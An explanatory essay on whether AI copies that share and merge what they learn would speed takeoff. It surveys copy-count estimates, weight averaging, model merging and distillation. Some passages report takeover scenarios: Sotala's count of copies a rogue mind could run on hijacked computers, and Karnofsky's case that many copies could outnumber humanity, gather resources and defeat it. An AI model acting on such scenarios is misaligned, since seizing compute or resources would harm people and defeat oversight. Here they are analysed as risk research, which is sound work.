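# Will AI copies' ability to share and merge what they learn make takeoff much faster?

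## The claim and where it came from

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months or less, while a gradual one would take years and have intermediate stages that people could watch and respond to. Writers argued about which to expect long before any AI came near human level. One early argument for a fast takeoff was that AI is software, so anyone who has one AI can make many copies of it. If the copies can also share what they learn, a population of AIs might advance in a way that no population of people ever has.

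### Weights, copies and running costs

Most of today's leading AI models are neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the network performs well. This list is a file that a computer can duplicate exactly. A copy of a model is one running instance of it, and all copies start from the same weights.

Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it. The developer trains the model once, and each additional copy then needs only its own inference compute.

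Duplicating the file passes on everything the model had learned up to that moment. After that, two copies working in different offices meet different problems, and the lessons of one do not reach the other unless somebody has a way to transfer them. Pooled learning is any method of making what separate copies learn available to all of them.

### More copies, faster copies, copies that share

Arguments for a fast takeoff tend to treat three separate advantages as one. An owner can run more copies or run each copy faster, and the copies can pool what they learn.

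Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper mostly about ethics, discuss the number of digital minds separately from their speed. They observe that even if only a few digital minds are affordable at first, the population could soon grow exponentially until it reached some other limit. They also think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. More copies and faster copies both require more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human. By that estimate, adding a second copy needs about as much extra hardware as doubling the first one's speed. Which helps more depends on the work, and only the extra speed helps with a chain of reasoning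 in which each step depends on the one before.

Pooling is different because chips alone do not make it possible. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, wrote that each new copy can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. This follows from duplicating a file. Copies that are already running and have diverged also need a method for exchanging what they have learned.

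### What a digital mind could gain, and on what conditions

Kaj Sotala, a researcher associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, compiled an early list of these advantages. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) uses "digital minds" to mean both AIs and "uploads", which are human minds moved into software. It sorts their possible advantages into four groups.

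Hardware advantages are greater speed, more parallel processing and more memory. Sotala notes that even a 10% edge in speed gives a mind more than an extra month every year. Self-improvement advantages come from a mind's access to its own code, which could let it replace its algorithms with better ones, add specialised mental modules, or edit out boredom. The co-operative advantages are the ones that concern copies. The last category, human handicaps, covers the biases and shortcuts in human reasoning that a digital mind might lack.

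Sotala lists four co-operative advantages, beginning with copyability. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, and in the United States the first 18 years alone cost $216,000 to $252,000, by the figures Sotala used. Copying a digital mind costs only the hardware to run the copy. Sotala also estimated how many copies a rogue mind could run. If it hijacked as many computers as the largest criminal networks of the day, each with a hundred times the power of a 2012 personal computer, and each copy needed 10^13 operations per second, it could run about 12,000 copies. That number changes in proportion to each of these guesses, and estimates of the computing power a mind needs ranged over many orders of magnitude.

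The next advantage is perfect co-operation. Large groups of people struggle to achieve even shared goals, because each member gains by letting the others do the work. Copies that had one goal and placed no value on their own survival would not have that problem. Sotala does not assume that copies would be like this, since uploads might co-operate no better than people do. In that case, having many copies working for the lowest wage could be a disadvantage to the uploads.

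Copies could also communicate better than people, who misunderstand each other partly because the same word calls up different concepts in different heads. Copies would share their concepts, and they could send far more information per second than speech carries. Skill transfer is the closest of the four to pooled learning. To the extent that skills come in separable modules, one mind that mastered a skill could give it to all the others.

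The qualifier "to the extent" matters. Sotala ends the survey with two conditions. The first is ample hardware, which copyability depends on. If hardware had run ahead of software, there could be room for many copies as soon as the first digital mind arrived. The second is that minds must be easy to understand and modify. Sotala lists co-operation, communication and transfer of skills among the advantages that would shrink if they were not. Copyability is rightly left off that list, since a file can be copied without being understood. The number of copies and what they can give each other therefore depend on different conditions, and either could be met without the other.

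Sotala also includes Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that limits the gains from adding processors. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). When nine-tenths of a task is parallel, a thousand processors finish it just under ten times faster. Sotala applies the law to a single mind on many processors, but the arithmetic is the same for many copies on a single project. The usual reply, which Sotala also gives, is that people with more processors take on bigger problems, and the parallel part of a problem tends to be the part that grows.

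Sotala was cautious about how quickly this would happen. Planning for a takeoff of hours or weeks makes sense as a worst case, because it leaves the least time to react. But Sotala thought that hard takeoff, the older name for a very fast one, had possibly received too much attention. Digital minds could stay fairly weak for years until a breakthrough changed their position, or rival coalitions of them could hold each other in check until the balance broke, and either course would also be dangerous.

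### Whether a crowd can replace a better mind

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the discussion much of its vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide from the same year, summarises the chapter that describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it grows by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry that cites the book, says the collective kind must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so a thousand competent copies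 of a programmer would fall well short.

The book also lists ten advantages of digital intelligence, five in hardware and five in software; AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. One is duplication, because faithful copies of a program can quickly fill the available hardware, while a human newborn inherits none of its parents' knowledge. Bostrom adds that a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the quarrels of human organisations. Another is memory sharing, because digital minds might swap files to pass on what people take years to teach each other. In Bostrom's illustration, a billion copies of a program periodically synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour.

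People who cite the billion copies often leave out Bostrom's caveat that direct transfer needs a standard format for what a mind knows. Transfer would therefore not work between just any two machine intelligences, or at all among the first uploads. Copies of one neural network start with a common format because they start with the same weights. The comparison to databases does not address the technical question of whether two copies still share a usable format after each has learned something different.

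Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence is best at its own kinds of task, which he calls its direct reach, so even a big enough collective could not directly stand in for a better mind at everything. But all the forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. That may settle the matter for someone worried about the far future, but the speed of takeoff depends on how long building them would take.

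On this question, *Superintelligence 5* is sceptical of collectives. A collective has to divide its work into parts, the parts have to communicate, and no member gets faster. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together find it only a bit sooner than one. A crowd's main advantage is that its members know different things and try different approaches. Copies of one model start out without that advantage and may all miss the same thing.

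In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, emphasizes a well-known test of a crowd against a single strong mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played a game over the internet against a "World Team". More than fifty thousand people took part, about five thousand voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars co-ordinated them. The team played far above the level of its best individual members, but Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves.

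Yudkowsky's explanation is that the players could only talk to each other. A player who had analysed a position couldn't copy that state of mind into a hundred colleagues so that each could follow up a slightly different idea, and the strongest player couldn't transfer any chess skill to the others. He thinks AIs probably could do both, and so would scale better. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the game is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kasparov was reading the team's discussion forum as they played. The game also provides no evidence about whether AIs can copy a skill from one to another, which is an assumption of the argument.

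### How much weight Yudkowsky puts on copying

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length over whether a single AI might improve itself explosively, an event nicknamed "foom". MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Copying and pooled thought are part of Yudkowsky's case, but a smaller part than readers might expect.

Yudkowsky uses them mainly to lower the estimate of humanity's research power. A naive count of every neuron in seven billion heads gives about 10^26 operations per second, which would make humanity a formidable rival. Yudkowsky reduces this figure because most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep. Each scientist also spent years in school learning what others already knew, whereas an AI project could, in Yudkowsky's phrase, be "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein". Scientists also share results through speech, which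 means every idea must be rebuilt in the listener's head. With these reductions, Yudkowsky suspects that one moderately well-funded project may be able to buy about as much effective power as humanity brings to a given research problem.

The same reasoning lies behind the report's thousands of "mutually telepathic Einsteins". People got far ahead of chimpanzees partly because language lets knowledge build up across many brains. If language was a threshold that people have only just crossed, minds that could transfer whole skills might pull ahead again. Yudkowsky considers the objection that the step from sharing nothing to sharing a little may have helped more than all the remaining steps together. In that case, a thousand perfect sharers would achieve less than a hundred million people who share one percent of what they know. He answers that the printing press only improved on speech and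 writing, yet seems to have brought larger gains than either. The example is suggestive but not conclusive, and Yudkowsky admits that claims about one-time gains are hard to confirm or refute from growth records.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about speed. In the mid-2000s he described a scenario in which an AI thought a million times faster than a person, so it could do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. By 2013 he considered it unlikely that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which AIs build better AIs. Chips had gained little serial speed since 2004, and waiting for a new chip factory would be a slow investment for an AI. He still expected AIs to think very fast eventually. Faster thinking would help least in fields like particle physics and astronomy, where researchers already have to wait their turn to use the instruments.

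Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to dominate. He thinks the field has advanced mainly through better software, with faster machines usually adding less. The central quantity in the report is the return on reinvestment, which is how much an AI's improvement of its own thinking adds to its ability to improve further. He compares it to the multiplication factor in a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if the factor is below one and explodes if it is comfortably above one. More hardware, and so more copies, might push an AI past that threshold, but he sees very little way to put a probability on that. He also could not rule out that a large organisation would build the first such AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start, which is closer to how the leading models of the 2020s were developed. Such an AI might already use so much computing power that little was left for copies.

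### The argument in four premises

Put together from these writers, the case that copying makes takeoff much faster has four premises:

1. Many copies exist as soon as one does.
2. What one copy learns, all can have.
3. Research speeds up with the number of copies.
4. The gain comes suddenly, and it comes to one project.

The fourth has two parts, speed and locality, and a takeoff could have one without the other. It could be fast everywhere at once, with many firms advancing together. In a local takeoff, a single project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world.

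Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker who made the best-known estimates of the number of copies, relies mostly on premise 1. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton relies on premise 2. Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano accept that AIs can be copied but dispute premise 4.

Sotala's argument depends on premise 1, if there is enough hardware, and on premise 2, if minds can be modified. It does not depend on premise 4, since a takeoff over decades also worries him. Bostrom's argument about a billion copies depends on premises 1 and 2. The 2009 essay does not rely on premise 3, because it describes the step from human level to superintelligence as "likely to be much quicker" than the road up to human level on the grounds that an AI might rewrite itself. It also treats the transition as enormously important whether it is abrupt and singular or gradual and spread among many.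 Only Yudkowsky holds premise 4, since he expects a local takeoff. He needs premise 3 only in an amended form, because he thinks that human science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists and that most of the reasons would not apply to AIs. If premise 2 failed, he would have to give up the telepathic Einsteins, but most of his case would still hold because he expects the sudden gain to come chiefly from better algorithms.

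## How many copies could run at once

The first premise, that many copies exist as soon as one does, is the easiest to quantify. The number of copies would equal the computing power available to the owner of the first human-level AI divided by the amount one copy needs. Estimates range from about 20,000 to several hundred million, mainly because people disagree about how much one copy would need.

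### Karnofsky's calculation

The best-known figure comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a developer trains a single AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training it takes 10^30 operations, or individual steps of arithmetic, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. If the developer then spends the same amount of computation on running the AI, it gets

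10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of running time. That is about 300 million years, so several hundred million copies could each run for a year. Karnofsky compares this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain and other biological benchmarks to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. Karnofsky adjusted them for an AI that arrives fairly early. His figure for the computation needed to run the AI is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. His figure for training is about ten times the amount the report projects will be available in 2036, and near the low end of its range for what might be necessary. Karnofsky says the report's central assumptions would give even more copies. But a tenfold error in either input changes the number of copies tenfold, and nobody had built such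 an AI to check the inputs against.

The result is an amount of running time, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer's machines needed a year to train the AI, they could run about 300 million copies at once. Faster machines that did the same training in 100 days could run more than a billion.

Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they worked together against it, because they could outnumber people and gather more resources. That could be true whether AI went on to far exceed human ability within months or stayed near human level for twenty years.

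Karnofsky adds a feedback loop that has more to do with speed. The copies could earn money and use it to rent or buy hardware for more copies, which might quickly bring their number into the billions. They could also research ways to run AI on less computing power, so that the same hardware could run more copies. Karnofsky thinks this could lead to explosive growth in the number of AIs, but he gives no rate and says it is hard to know how quickly such a population could make money or develop technology. Once the AIs had rented the chips that already exist, more money would let them add copies only as fast as factories could make new chips. Efficiency research isn't limited by chip production, so it matters more to the case for a fast takeoff.

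### Why costlier models bring more copies

In *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why an AI so expensive to train would be cheap enough to run by the hundred million.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computation it needs for each token is proportional to its number of weights. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a widely used rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, a model should train on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with ten times as many weights therefore trains on ten times as many tokens, and each token takes ten times as much computation. Training the bigger model takes a hundred times as much computation, but running it takes only ten times as much. If both models train in the same amount of time, the bigger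 one needs a hundred times as much hardware, and that hardware can run ten times as many copies of the bigger model as the smaller model's hardware can run of the smaller one.

In Finnveden's notation, the hardware used to train a model with p weights for N seconds on m tokens per weight can then run the model at 3mp/N tokens per second. The factor of 3 reflects that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. For a model with 10^14 weights trained for a year on 20 tokens per weight, that is about 200 million tokens per second.

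By this formula, a human-level AI developed early, with a smaller training run, would have fewer copies. But a small training run would also leave most of the world's chips free to run more copies. Finnveden gets a rough lower bound by supposing that a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time of writing spent a year training one model and then switched to running it. Those chips could process about 23 million tokens per second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. Karnofsky's estimate is about 600 times larger because he assumes about 30 times as much total computation and about a twentieth as much per copy.

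Finnveden concludes that AIs will be numerous before they are very good. Even at 23 million tokens per second, AIs would produce far more tokens each second than there are human AI researchers thinking at any moment. If one token were worth as much as one second of a researcher's thought, AIs would already be doing most of the research. They should therefore overtake human researchers earlier, while each token is still worth less than that. This assumes that numbers or speed can make up for lower quality. If they can't, Finnveden notes, people would do most AI research until AIs became good enough, and AIs would then outproduce them by a huge margin. A large population could therefore make the transition more gradual or more abrupt, depending on how well many weak thinkers can replace a few strong ones.

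### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, similarly estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on its hardware in the period of GPT-5, the model it released in 2025. A human-equivalent worker is enough running AI to do one person's work on tasks the AI can do.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the company's hardware and ChatGPT's usage. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour workday. The models' daily output is therefore equivalent to that of 80 million workers, if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

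The other method uses a set of software tasks for which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, knows how long people take. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour workday. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million human workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

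OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do however many tokens it used. But even the bottom of the interval is forty times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. A very large AI workforce therefore existed before any AI could do all of a person's job, much as Finnveden expected.

Epoch AI also tried a method closer to Karnofsky's, dividing OpenAI's available computation by that of a human brain. OpenAI's hardware for running models could do about 10^25 operations a day. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second, that is enough for about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times larger.

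Much of the disagreement comes from what each method counts as a day's work. The brain method counts everything a brain does in 24 hours, including seeing, moving and sleeping, which comes to nearly 10^20 operations. The median of 7 million workers implies that GPT-5 did a day's work with about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. Counting only eight hours of brain activity would triple the brain method's estimate of the number of workers, and using Karnofsky's 10^14 operations per second would multiply that estimate by ten. Estimates of the brain's operations are also very uncertain. Counting tokens better indicates how much work a company can get from its chips, provided that METR's software tasks are a fair sample of the work in question.

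### More chips, and more demand for them

OpenAI has added a lot of hardware since then. For its worker estimate, Epoch AI assumed that the company had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the figure at about 1.7 million by the end of 2025, after growing about fourfold a year. With the same share of chips running models and the same number of tokens per task, the median estimate would rise from 7 million workers to about 11 million. Another year of fourfold growth, which Epoch AI thought likely for 2026, would take it above 40 million.

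In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a population of about this size. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. The resources that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he says this matches the size of the computing clusters expected by about 2027. To convey the danger, he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. The two numbers are consistent, since millions of copies at ten times human speed would do about as much thinking as tens of millions of people. But the millions of copies are part of his definition of powerful AI, which he repeats from a 2024 essay. He doesn't derive them from the cost of running such a model, which nobody knew.

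The computing power each copy needs also depends on its task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could produce with a large open model called Kimi K2.6. They could produce 20 billion tokens per second if each request included 8,000 tokens to read, but only 500 million per second if each included 128,000, which is closer to what an AI agent handles on a long task. The same chips would therefore support only one-fortieth as many copies on long tasks, the kind of work that matters most for research.

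The chips are also already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold. A developer that wanted millions of copies for its own research would probably have to take chips from paying customers or outbid other companies for more.

### Fewer, smarter AIs at first

Karnofsky and Finnveden both assume that developers make models more capable mainly by spending computation on training. Since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, developers have also done so by letting a model think longer, using more tokens per task. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that this could make the first population of copies much smaller, because the first AI to match top human experts might need an enormous amount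 of computation for each problem.

In Greenblatt's deliberately rough example, the first such AIs cost ten times as much as the experts they match, or $3,000 an hour instead of $300. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute at the time. If that tripled each year, it would reach about $15 million an hour in three years, enough to run 5,000 AIs. They could work around the clock, about four times as many hours as a person, so they would equal 20,000 experts.

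The spending forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $50 billion in 2026. The weak point is Greenblatt's assumption that the AIs would cost ten times as much as human experts. If they cost a tenth as much as the experts, the same budget would buy the equivalent of 2 million experts.

Greenblatt later gave one reason to doubt that costs are heading towards the higher figure. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more tokens partly because they now do bigger jobs, for which people also charge more. If a task takes a person twice as long and an AI twice as many tokens, the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost stays the same, and so does the number of human-equivalent workers. That number falls only when the fraction rises. Greenblatt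 suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, although the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did depend on one. This is an informed guess, because the graphs in the piece use invented data to illustrate the idea.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls by a factor of five to ten each year, Epoch AI estimates very roughly in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was still about a third of o4-mini's. The trend may slow, because models below some size probably can't be capable agents. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the trend, because many cheap models are trained on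 another model's outputs (distillation), and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

If spending triples each year while costs fall by a factor of five to ten, the number of copies grows 15 to 30 times a year. Starting from 20,000, it would pass a million in 14 to 17 months. Greenblatt thinks a shortage of three months or less is plausible, because the first expert-level AIs would themselves speed up the research that makes AI cheaper. That estimate already assumes much of what people who expect a fast takeoff are trying to show. Without that acceleration, the first premise becomes true only after a year or more. Greenblatt adds that by the time expert-level AIs were plentiful, their owner might also have a few AIs well beyond any human expert.

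### Better copies as well as more copies

All these counts hold the quality of each copy fixed. A developer with extra chips could also train a better model, which would improve every copy. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property.

Epoch AI builds a simple model of this advantage. Let T be training compute and I be inference compute. The model assumes that doubling I, with T fixed, doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. It also assumes that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other, so that dividing T by some number x leaves output unchanged if I is multiplied by x^c. These assumptions imply that

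output is proportional to I × T^c.

The exponent c measures how much inference compute a better-trained model saves. Epoch AI's earlier research suggested a value around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose c = 1 and a company uses 10^26 operations for training and another 10^26 for running copies. If it doubles both, output quadruples, because the company has twice as much compute for running copies and each unit achieves twice as much. If it spent all the extra compute on running more copies of the old model, output would only triple.

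Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AIs make computer chips and use all of them to run and train more AI. The stock of chips would grow at a higher rate each time it doubled, so growth would be faster than exponential. This is a much stronger result than Karnofsky gets from a single batch of copies, but it comes from a toy model in which chips never wear out.

The trade between training and running also works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that returns can keep increasing as long as the trade works within some fixed range of ratios between T and I. Even then, returns must eventually stop increasing, because producing a token always takes some minimum of computation, and beyond some point more training no longer improves a model's performance on a given task. In a real economy, a large increase in AI output would also push down the price of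 what the AIs sell.

The most important assumption for takeoff is that output grows in proportion to the number of copies. This is reasonable for customer service, where each copy can serve different customers, but much less so for research, where copies may repeat each other's work or wait for the same experiment to finish.

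## Whether copies can combine what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton makes the best-known case that copies can pool what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he bases it on a difference in hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precisely made chips, but any of them can run exactly the same model, so the model isn't lost when a machine fails. A brain learns by exploiting the quirks of its own wiring, so its knowledge is lost when it dies. Hinton says the same would be true of low-power analog computers built to imitate brains. A newer one could learn from an older one only by mimicking its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

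Identical digital copies can combine what they learn more quickly. Each copy studies a different dataset and computes changes to its weights, and the copies then average those changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

AI copies that exchange weight changes can send each other far more data than people can through language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, and that the largest models have roughly 5 trillion weights. At ten bits a word, an hour of language carries 20,000 bits. One exchange of changes to 5 trillion weights, at 16 bits each, carries 80 trillion bits, or about four billion times as much. This ratio overstates the copies' advantage, because most of the bits in a weight change are redundant or noise, while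 one good sentence can convey the result of a year's work.

Hinton's example also comes from training, and its copies read text side by side and never do a job. Whether copies that have learned different things on separate jobs can combine what they learned in the same way depends mostly on how far their weights have diverged.

### Copies that stay in step

To train a large model, a developer loads a copy of it onto each of many groups of chips and gives each copy different text. Each copy predicts its text, measures its error and computes a gradient, which lists the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The copies average their gradients and all apply the same change, so they stay identical. If three copies compute changes of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.05 for the same weight, all three change it by the average, +0.02.

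Averaging the copies' gradients gives the same result as if one copy had read all the text itself, because the average of the gradients is exactly the gradient of the average error. But the copies have to send a number for every weight at every step, which takes very fast connections. Extra copies make each step more accurate, but the copies still have to take the steps in order. Adding another thousand copies helps little once the average is accurate enough.

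Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, reduces how much groups of chips need to communicate during training. Each group trains alone for several hundred steps, then the groups average their accumulated changes and all continue from the result. In DeepMind's tests on small language models, eight groups did as well as constantly synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. This is the closest existing method to Bostrom's idea of copies that synchronise every hour. However, the groups were all learning the same task, and each word they predicted could be checked immediately against the text. A copy working in an accounts department would not get such constant feedback.

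### Copies that have learned different things

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model further on chemistry and another on law. Researchers can combine the two copies without retraining, which is called merging. In a simplified model with only two weights, (1.0, 2.0), chemistry training might change them to (1.4, 2.0) and legal training to (1.0, 1.7). Averaging the two copies' weights gives (1.2, 1.85), which keeps half of each change. Task arithmetic first subtracts the original weights from each copy's weights, leaving a "task vector" of (+0.4, 0) for chemistry and (0, −0.3) for law. Adding both vectors to the original weights gives (1.4, 1.7), which keeps both changes in full.

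The example works because the two specialists changed different weights. If chemistry training had changed a weight by +0.4 and law training had changed the same weight by −0.4, the sum would have been zero and the merged model would have kept neither change. Adding many task vectors at full strength can also move the weights far from any values reached in training, so in practice people scale the vectors down.

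Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what happens as the number of specialists grows. They took models from the Qwen2.5 family in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and trained nine specialists from each: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in code. They then merged these in groups of every size from one to nine, using four methods, and tested 10,866 merged models on text that the models had not seen. The score was the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text. The average loss followed a simple formula:

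loss = floor + A/(k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, b is a small correction, and the floor is the level that loss can't fall below, however many specialists there are. Both the floor and A were smaller for bigger models. If b is zero, going from one specialist to two halves the loss above the floor, going from one to five cuts it by 80%, and going from one to nine cuts it by 89%. The measured curves flatten at around five or six specialists.

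Merging came close to the performance of one model trained on all the subjects together and took almost no computation, which is encouraging for a developer with nine specialists but less so for one with a million copies. Wang and colleagues hold the total weight of the task vectors fixed, so each of k specialists counts for 1/k. As k grows, what the specialists have in common stays and what is peculiar to each one fades. By that arithmetic, something that only one copy in a million had learned would enter the merged model at a millionth of its strength, even though rare discoveries are the ones a developer would most want to share.

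Nine specialists are far fewer than a million, and the paper's theory doesn't cover methods that learn how much weight to give each specialist. Such a method might pick out the rare lesson, but it would first have to identify which copy had learned something valuable, a step that averaging doesn't require.

### Models with no common ancestor

Averaging two models' weights fails badly when the models started from different random weights. For example, a tiny network might have one neuron that responds to fur and another that responds to wheels, while a second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Both work equally well. But if they are averaged position by position, each neuron in the result responds half to fur and half to wheels, so the network cannot tell a cat from a car.

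The solution is to reorder the neurons of one network before averaging, which doesn't change its behaviour as long as the connections move too. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can also be changed in other ways without affecting their behaviour. For instance, one can rotate the coordinate system in which a transformer represents information and compensate elsewhere in its weights. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for these changes as well as reordering. They were the first to blend separately trained image transformers, and separately trained versions of the small language model GPT-2, with little or no loss of performance.

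Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to larger models by adjusting both networks towards each other instead of fitting one to the other. They measured the barrier, which is how far the loss of the worst blend of the two models exceeds the average loss of the originals. For two Pythia language models with a billion weights each, the barrier was 4.60 without alignment, which means the blend typically gave the correct next word about a hundredth of the probability that the originals did. An older method that makes the weights as similar as possible did no better, at 4.75. The learned alignment of Theus and colleagues reduced the barrier to 0.42. Li and Shen reduced it to 0.23, which means the blend typically gave the correct word about four-fifths of the original probability.

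The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, so size alone does not determine how high the barrier is. The method also needs two models that have compatible designs and divide text into tokens the same way.

A low barrier shows only that merging does little harm. For copies to pool what they learn, the merged network must also retain what each original learned. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) tested this by merging a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. It also merged image classifiers that had each been trained on a different five of ten categories. The method reorders the neurons so that the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible, then adds their weights. The merged network's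 predictions came close to those from running both originals and combining their outputs. These networks are very small, and there is little reason to expect the result to carry over to a leading language model without much more work.

Merging copies of one model doesn't require any of this, since they share an ancestor. It matters for rival companies, and so for the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether separate AI projects would share their gains. For now, a company that obtained a competitor's weights could run them, but probably could not average them into its own.

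### Distillation and written notes

Distillation avoids the problem of matching weights because the student model learns from the teacher's outputs, so the two can have completely different designs. Hinton calls this process slow and painful, although a digital teacher can produce millions of examples. The student still has to train on them, and it learns only what appears in the collected outputs.

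*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) cites AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion to use distillation to combine what agents learn. Specialised agents would do jobs, and a central model would then train on what all of them had learned. Unlike averaging, this would let the developer repeat a rare lesson many times so that it isn't lost among much more common experiences.

Distillation also works on other people's models. Patel notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks the gap is short because rivals can distil a model's data through its public interface, though its training tricks stay hidden. A company that pools its copies' experience into a product may therefore let competitors extract that experience too.

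The simplest way for copies to share what they learn is to write it down. One copy saves a note or a program, and every other copy can read or run it without any training. But it is unclear how much a note can convey. Patel (2025) imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away, and giving the next beginner written notes on her mistakes. No student would play well on the first try, however many had come before. He reports a milder version of the problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the session summary no longer included the reason for it.

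The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts the saxophone analogy. A model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes at once, look up far more, and write tools for its successors. Mowshowitz thinks that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone more or less perfectly. A programmer would record the reason for the forgotten improvement in a code comment. These are good answers for work that leaves a written trail, as much of AI research does. They are weaker for skills that people often can't explain, such as judging what a particular client will like.

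### The firm that learns as one mind

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay from early 2025, gives the most ambitious picture of how copies could combine what they learn. In it, a company copies its best engineers by the million and runs under "Mega-Sundar", a central AI modelled on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mega-Sundar sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. Instead of relying on averaging, it would take in written summaries, exchange internal representations directly with its copies, or have specific insights edited into its weights. Patel expects the firm to preserve all of the copies' unwritten know-how. No existing merging method comes close to that. He gave the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and in a footnote he wonders whether AIs might do better to keep communicating in discrete tokens, since having to compress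 a thought can improve it.

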